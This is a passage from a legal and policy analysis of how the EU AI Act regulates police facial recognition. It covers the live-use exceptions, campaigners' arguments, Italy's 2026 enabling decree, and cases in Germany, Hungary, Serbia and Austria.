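"You cannot safeguard the violation of a fundamental human right", Jakubowska wrote. That is true, but supporters deny that a well-regulated search is a violation. EU law allows the state to interfere with a right if the law provides for the interference and it is necessary and proportionate. But the state may never damage the "essence" of the right, for any purpose.

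Jakubowska and Naranjo argued that blanket biometric surveillance compromises the essence of the right to privacy. They relied on the *Schrems* judgment of 2015, in which the Court of Justice held that generalised access to the content of people's electronic communications does so. A year earlier, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the same court had found that storing data about everyone's communications, without the content, does not. They acknowledged this in a footnote. Their argument therefore depends largely on whether scanning a face and deleting the template is more like reading everyone's letters or noting who wrote to whom. For a short search, it seems closer to the latter.

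Jakubowska and Naranjo also wrote specifically of "constant, real-time surveillance", and a three-hour search is not constant. Their strongest legal argument against safeguards therefore holds only if the claim about near-permanent use is true.

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who has headed the EDPS since 2019, reached the same conclusion by weighing harms against benefits. In *Towards the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), he objected that these systems process the data of an indiscriminate number of people to identify only a few. He said sufficient safeguards were impossible, so a blanket ban was the only viable solution. Lareo had given an example at the 2021 workshop. The law requires police to tell people that their data is being processed, but nobody can expect every visitor to a city to read a website first. He thought this problem was "most likely impossible to solve".

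A full ban would rule out live recognition even in the rare cases where it would save someone. Jakubowska responded by asking whether such a "risky and unreliable technology" would really help in an emergency. This is a fair question about the evidence, but it doesn't address what should happen if the technology does help. The EDPS's representatives were more direct. Lareo compared live recognition with research on human embryos, and Wiewiórowski compared it with heritable genome editing, which a Council of Europe convention prohibits. Societies sometimes forbid a technology whatever its benefits. It is coherent to treat live recognition this way, but anyone who does has to accept that a child may one day die because of the ban.

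Not all privacy regulators have gone that far. Daniel Therrien, Canada's former privacy commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that police facial recognition can be acceptable in serious cases such as missing children, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He was speaking of the technology in general, not only of live use. Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* reports that the EDPB's later guidelines treat identifying abducted children as compatible with EU law but call RBI in public spaces "highly undesirable". The EDPB's two positions are consistent if, for example, an officer who has already found a child compares that one face with a list of missing children.

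### CDT Europe's proposal and forensic searches

CDT Europe, the Brussels office of the American digital-rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, built its proposal on this kind of distinction. CDT's *The Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition AI Tech in Policing* (2023) defines a scan as untargeted if the system checks all the faces in a video against a watchlist, live or afterwards. In a targeted scan, someone picks out one face in an image and searches for it in a permitted database. CDT wanted to ban untargeted scanning by police and to allow targeted scans only if a court first found good reasons to believe that the person had committed a serious crime. Police could never arrest anyone on the basis of a match alone, and the defence would learn which algorithm, photograph and settings the police had used and what other matches the system had returned.

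For live recognition, this is as strict as a full ban. CDT considered a targeted scan in real time "not technically possible", because a human has to choose the face first. The closest an officer could get is to photograph one suspect in the street and submit the picture. Police could not scan a station for a missing girl or search last night's recordings for her, because the software would have to check everyone else too. Searching for her would also fail the test for a targeted scan, because she is not suspected of a crime.

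CDT's distinction helps reconcile two of Jakubowska's views. In June 2023 she wrote for EDRi that the Parliament's bans would allow "forensics to continue", apparently with approval, but regretted that they did not cover all post RBI. The week before, in Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023), she and her colleague Sarah Chander had promised that the campaign would keep fighting for protection from "all retrospective RBI". These views are consistent if forensics means comparing one suspect's face with a police database and post RBI means running software over footage of a crowd. EDRi made much the same distinction. It called a system remote if it can scan more than one person, possibly without their knowledge, and gave a video of a protest as an example.

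But Jakubowska and colleagues opened their article against post RBI with a case that does not fit this distinction. After a burglary at a French logistics company in 2019, police ran facial recognition on the security footage, using a government database of 8 million facial images. The system listed 200 possible suspects. Police charged one of them, "Mr H", without physical evidence linking him to the crime. The court refused to let his lawyer find out how the system had compiled the list, and sentenced him to 18 months in prison. This was a forensic search for burglars, and the other people whose faces it processed were in the database rather than in a crowd on the street. CDT's rules on arrests and disclosure would have given Mr H more protection than a ban on scanning crowds.

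## What became of the exceptions in law and in use

The Parliament gave up its full ban in the trilogue. After three days of talks, negotiators agreed late on 8 December 2023 to forbid live recognition by police in public places except for three purposes, much as the Commission had proposed in 2021. In their announcements, the Parliament described safeguards and "narrow exceptions", while the Council stressed that police must be able to use AI in their work. Jakubowska said it was hard to be excited about a law that took the EU's first steps towards legalising live public facial recognition. She credited the Parliament with fighting to limit the damage, but called the package on biometric surveillance "at best lukewarm". On 13 March 2024 the full Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, so most of those who had voted for a full ban accepted the compromise.

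EDRi published its guide to the final text in May 2024 under the network's own name. It described the bans as "full of holes" and noted that no EU country had ever expressly allowed live public facial recognition. EDRi also pointed out that member states may pass stricter laws than the Act, and thought Austria and Germany were likely to do so.

### What Article 5 permits

The ban is in Article 5(1)(h) and has applied since 2 February 2025. Police may use live RBI in public places only for

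1. the targeted search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and the search for missing persons;
2. the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack where the threat is "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable";
3. the search for a suspect in an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

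Annex II lists 16 offences, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery and environmental crime. The Commission's draft covered twice as many and set the sentence threshold a year lower, so the Parliament won a narrower exception for suspects. The final text is looser on terrorism than on other threats, because an attack need only be foreseeable, not imminent.

Paragraphs 2 to 7 add the conditions. One is that police may only confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", which uses "targeted" in the supporters' sense. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 explain this and other limits in more detail. Police must also weigh how many people the scan affects, including passers-by, and what kind of people they are, against the harm they hope to prevent. The law thus treats scanning a crowd as a harm that a good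 enough reason can outweigh.

Because the single-target rule gives way for terrorist threats, that exception leaves the most room for long or repeated use.

The three exceptions apply only where a member state has passed a law setting out which of them it allows, which Annex II offences count and who approves each use. Without such a law, police may not scan faces in a station, even to find a kidnapped child.

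### A search for one girl under Italian law

Italy now has such a law. Its cabinet gave final approval on 4 August 2026, according to *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026), a summary by the builders' association ANCE. The rules took effect on 30 September, as Zazoom reported in *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026).

Before police use a facial recognition system to search for a missing person, the Act requires them to assess how it affects fundamental rights. The assessment must cover how long and how often the system will run, whom it will affect and who will supervise it. Police must also register the system in an EU database, though in urgent cases they may register it afterwards.

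To use facial recognition to find a missing person, the provincial police chief or a commander of the Carabinieri sends a reasoned request to the public prosecutor in the district capital. The authorisation must name the person, the area and the period, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*. The period can last up to fifteen days, and the prosecutor can extend it by another fifteen. Police then put the person's photograph in a reference database created only for this search, which they must delete when the authorisation expires, according to the deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, and news agencies cited in Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026).

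If police cannot wait, they may start after telling the prosecutor, even orally. They then have 24 hours to file the request, and the prosecutor has another 24 to decide. At a station with 200,000 passengers a day, the cameras could scan 400,000 faces before the decision and 3 million in a full fifteen-day search. These figures count commuters each time they pass.

When the system sends an alert, two trained people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The force also has to notify the data protection authority and the authority that enforces the Act. If the prosecutor refuses, the search stops and police must delete what they collected.

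With cameras already in place, this procedure can be fast enough, but the urgency rule could be stretched. The Commission's guidelines let police start without approval only when getting it first is "effectively and objectively impossible". The Italian government's explanatory report on its June draft, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), describes urgency as a risk of serious and irreparable harm. A missing child almost always faces such a risk, even when police could quickly reach the prosecutor by phone.

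In some countries the search might avoid this procedure. Where national law treats looking for missing people as an administrative rather than a criminal matter, the guidelines put it outside the police ban, and the EU's general data protection law (GDPR) applies instead. The GDPR also restricts facial recognition heavily, but it does not require a judge to approve each search. The guidelines likewise place private companies that look for criminals on their own behalf under the rules for high-risk systems. EDRi disagrees and considers all RBI by anyone other than the police already prohibited.

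### Recorded footage and national security

Article 26(10) regulates post RBI, and it is much more permissive.

| | Live RBI by police | Post RBI by police |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects | 16 kinds of offence, maximum sentence of at least four years | any criminal offence |
| Approval | a court or independent authority, before use | a court or administrative authority, before use or within 48 hours |
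| Exception to prior approval | urgent cases, with a request within 24 hours | none needed for a first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence |
| Enabling law under the Act | required | not expressly required |

The article forbids "untargeted" use without any link to an offence, a proceeding, a genuine threat of crime or a specific missing person. Police could still run a week of station footage through the software to find one burglar, because the burglary is the required link. The exemption for a first identification covers much of what detectives want from the technology, including the kind of search that led French police to Mr H.

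The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. France had asked for an exclusion reaching beyond the armed forces, and it largely got one. The word "exclusively" is the main limit, so a camera system that police also use against ordinary crime has to follow the Act for that use.

The Digital Omnibus, a package loosening several EU digital laws, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, according to *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* (Padella, 2026). The delay should cover both Article 26(10) and the rule that two people confirm each match, since both are among those duties. The ban on live recognition appears unchanged. Four days after the amendment took effect, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) listed the same three exceptions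 and quoted a Commission spokesperson who called the prohibition clear.

### How closely Italy kept to the exceptions

Italy has adopted all three exceptions. Article 8 of its decree covers missing people, victims and serious threats, while a new article in the code of criminal procedure covers live searches for suspects. In written evidence published by the lower house (Camera dei deputati, 2026), a lawyer therefore distinguished live use for prevention from live use in criminal proceedings, and both from facial recognition in recordings.

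The wording goes slightly beyond the Act in places. The June draft let police locate people "dynamically", which suggests following them from camera to camera, and it included people who were merely "identifiable" in relation to a threat. The version approved in August requires police to delete data from an unauthorised search but exempts data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". Italy's data protection authority warned in July that the exemption was too vague, but the government kept it without listing the cases it covers.

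The choice of a prosecutor is also open to challenge. Il Post pointed out that in other parts of criminal procedure an impartial judge gives such approval, whereas the prosecutor represents one side. Italian prosecutors are independent of the government, which counts in the decree's favour. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021, in an Estonian case about telephone data, that a prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough to approve access. That reasoning is a bigger problem for searches for suspects than for searches for missing people, where there may be no prosecution in view. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reported that the final version added a double check by prosecutor and judge, but Sisto did not explain how they would divide the work.

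Most of the public argument was about Article 10, on post RBI. It lets police add recognition software to existing cameras and switch it on after a crime to identify people already under suspicion. The draft would also have let police collect the biometric data of everyone who passed through squares, stadiums and other places with public-order concerns, and keep it for seven days in case somebody committed a crime. Criminal lawyers cited in Domani's *L'Ia all'italiana* objected that this would biometrically identify an undifferentiated crowd in advance, instead of making a targeted search for a suspect.

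Cimmarusti reported in *Security with AI* that the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, promised there would be no blanket "Big Brother" surveillance. The government argued that collecting the data and recognising a face were separate steps, and that recognition would happen only after an offence. Separating the steps may have kept the plan outside the ban on live recognition, but it does not protect passers-by whose faces the police measure and store without suspecting them of anything.

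The data protection authority wanted the text to state that analysis could begin only after a crime, and thought the list of places was too broad. Benifei, who had negotiated the Act and now criticised how his own country was applying it, announced an urgent question to the Commission. Parties within the governing coalition were also uneasy. In August the cabinet restricted how police may use and reprocess data collected in public places. It also ruled out a permanent biometric archive, though this does not prevent police from keeping data for a week. Police must also now ask the prosecutor for authorisation within 24 hours of switching on the system (Cimmarusti, *Real-time facial recognition*), which is half the time the Act will allow.

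Italy is the best evidence so far for the prediction that the exceptions would spread. Its government could cite the EU's permission, and it copied the exceptions into national law almost point by point. Its plan to store data on whole crowds is weaker evidence that the exceptions also grow, because the plan came under the rules for recordings and the government had to back down at least partly. McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*, placed the Italian move amid a flurry of activity over live recognition in Europe. The legal power is too new to have a record of use that can be compared with London's.

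### Frankfurt, and countries without a law

The German state of Hesse used the exceptions before Italy did. It amended its police law in December 2024, seven months after EDRi had named Germany in its guide as a country likely to close them off. In July 2025, Frankfurt's police began live recognition with fixed cameras in the district around the main station. They may look for missing people, for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for people who pose a terrorist threat. The cameras stay in place between searches, so Frankfurt comes close to the standing network Jakubowska feared, though police need a court order to search.

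The German federal government's plans mainly concern comparing suspects' faces with pictures on the internet, a power that the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised security authorities in their 2025 coalition agreement. The previous government tried to introduce a similar power after a knife attack in Solingen, but the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, blocked that bill in October 2024. These searches are a form of post RBI and fall outside the three exceptions. But they could violate the Act's separate ban on building facial databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet.

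Sweden's government has also proposed a law that would use the exceptions. France, which had pushed hard for them in the Council, had not passed such a law by the end of 2025. Its law for the 2024 Olympics allowed trials of software that detects abandoned bags or crowd surges, but excluded facial recognition. A Senate bill to test live recognition made no progress in the National Assembly.

Most other member states had no enabling law by then either. In those countries the Act in effect bans all live recognition by police, except for searches that fall outside it because they count as administrative or national security matters. Treaty opt-outs largely exempt Danish and Irish police from these rules. Jakubowska had predicted that campaigners would soon be fighting enabling laws in all 27 member states. That has not happened, although two years is a short time for national legislation.

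### Hungary and Serbia

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to ban gatherings that breach the country's law against showing or "promoting" homosexuality to minors. The obvious target was Budapest Pride. People who attend a banned event commit a petty offence and risk a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. A related change let the authorities use facial recognition to identify people suspected of any petty offence, where previously they had needed a more serious reason.

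Police would breach the Act if they used this power live, because attending a banned march is not an offence listed in Annex II, does not carry a four-year sentence and is unrelated to missing people or terrorism. Hungarian and European rights groups argued that the system was in effect real-time because police could send pictures for comparison during an event. A later comparison counts as post RBI, and the Act's specific rules for that were not yet in force. The fundamental rights to privacy and assembly applied in either case.

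The Hungarian government did not need an exception for missing children to use facial recognition on a demonstration, and a stricter Article 5 would not have prevented it from passing the law. The case is therefore not evidence that narrow exceptions grow. It is a much better illustration of Kolaja's question about the worst politician in control of the cameras. It also complicates the claim about chilling effects. The police banned Pride, but it went ahead on 28 June 2025 with well over 100,000 people, by the organisers' estimate, making it the largest Pride the city had seen, though nobody can count those who stayed at home. In July, the police announced that they would not take action against the participants.

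Serbia installed cameras capable of facial recognition before it had a law permitting their use for biometric surveillance. The interior ministry announced in 2019 that it would install the Huawei cameras across Belgrade. In September 2021, after protests at home and abroad, it withdrew a draft police law that would have legalised such surveillance. The government withdrew a second draft in December 2022, the same month it appeared. Serbia is not an EU member, and neither draft relied on the Act, which did not yet exist in final form. Although opponents defeated both drafts, the episode supports Jakubowska's worry about infrastructure, since a government that has paid for such cameras has a reason to keep asking for permission to use them.

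### Regulators in Austria and Italy

Austria's data protection authority ruled against the police in a case about post RBI, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, published in July 2026 by epicenter.works, the digital-rights group that brought the complaint. Police had photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna in March 2023 and compared his face with a database of more than 600,000. They opened a criminal investigation and later dropped it because he had committed no crime. He learned about the facial recognition only when he asked to see his data.

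The police had relied on a provision written for managing fingerprint records, which the authority found too general. EU data protection law for the police requires national law to define the purpose and the data involved. Sensitive data such as faces also need safeguards in the law itself, so the interior ministry's internal rules were not enough. epicenter.works concluded that every such comparison made since 2020 under this provision alone had been unlawful.

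This was a search for one selected face in a police database, which CDT would permit with a court's approval. The ruling did not concern the Act's exceptions for live use, so it does not support the prediction about them. It gives some practical support to EDRi's view, set out in its guide, that post RBI is in effect banned until a country updates its laws. Article 26(10) has no express rule to that effect, but the Austrian authority reached a similar result for this provision through data protection law.

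In 2021 Italy's data protection authority blocked the police's SARI Real Time facial recognition system because it lacked an adequate legal basis. Biometric Update's *Real time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority* reports that the authority called for rules on when police could use such a system, whom they could put on the watchlist and what would happen after a false match. A ruling of this kind protects people only until parliament or government supplies the missing law, and the Italian government gave the police a legal basis five years later.
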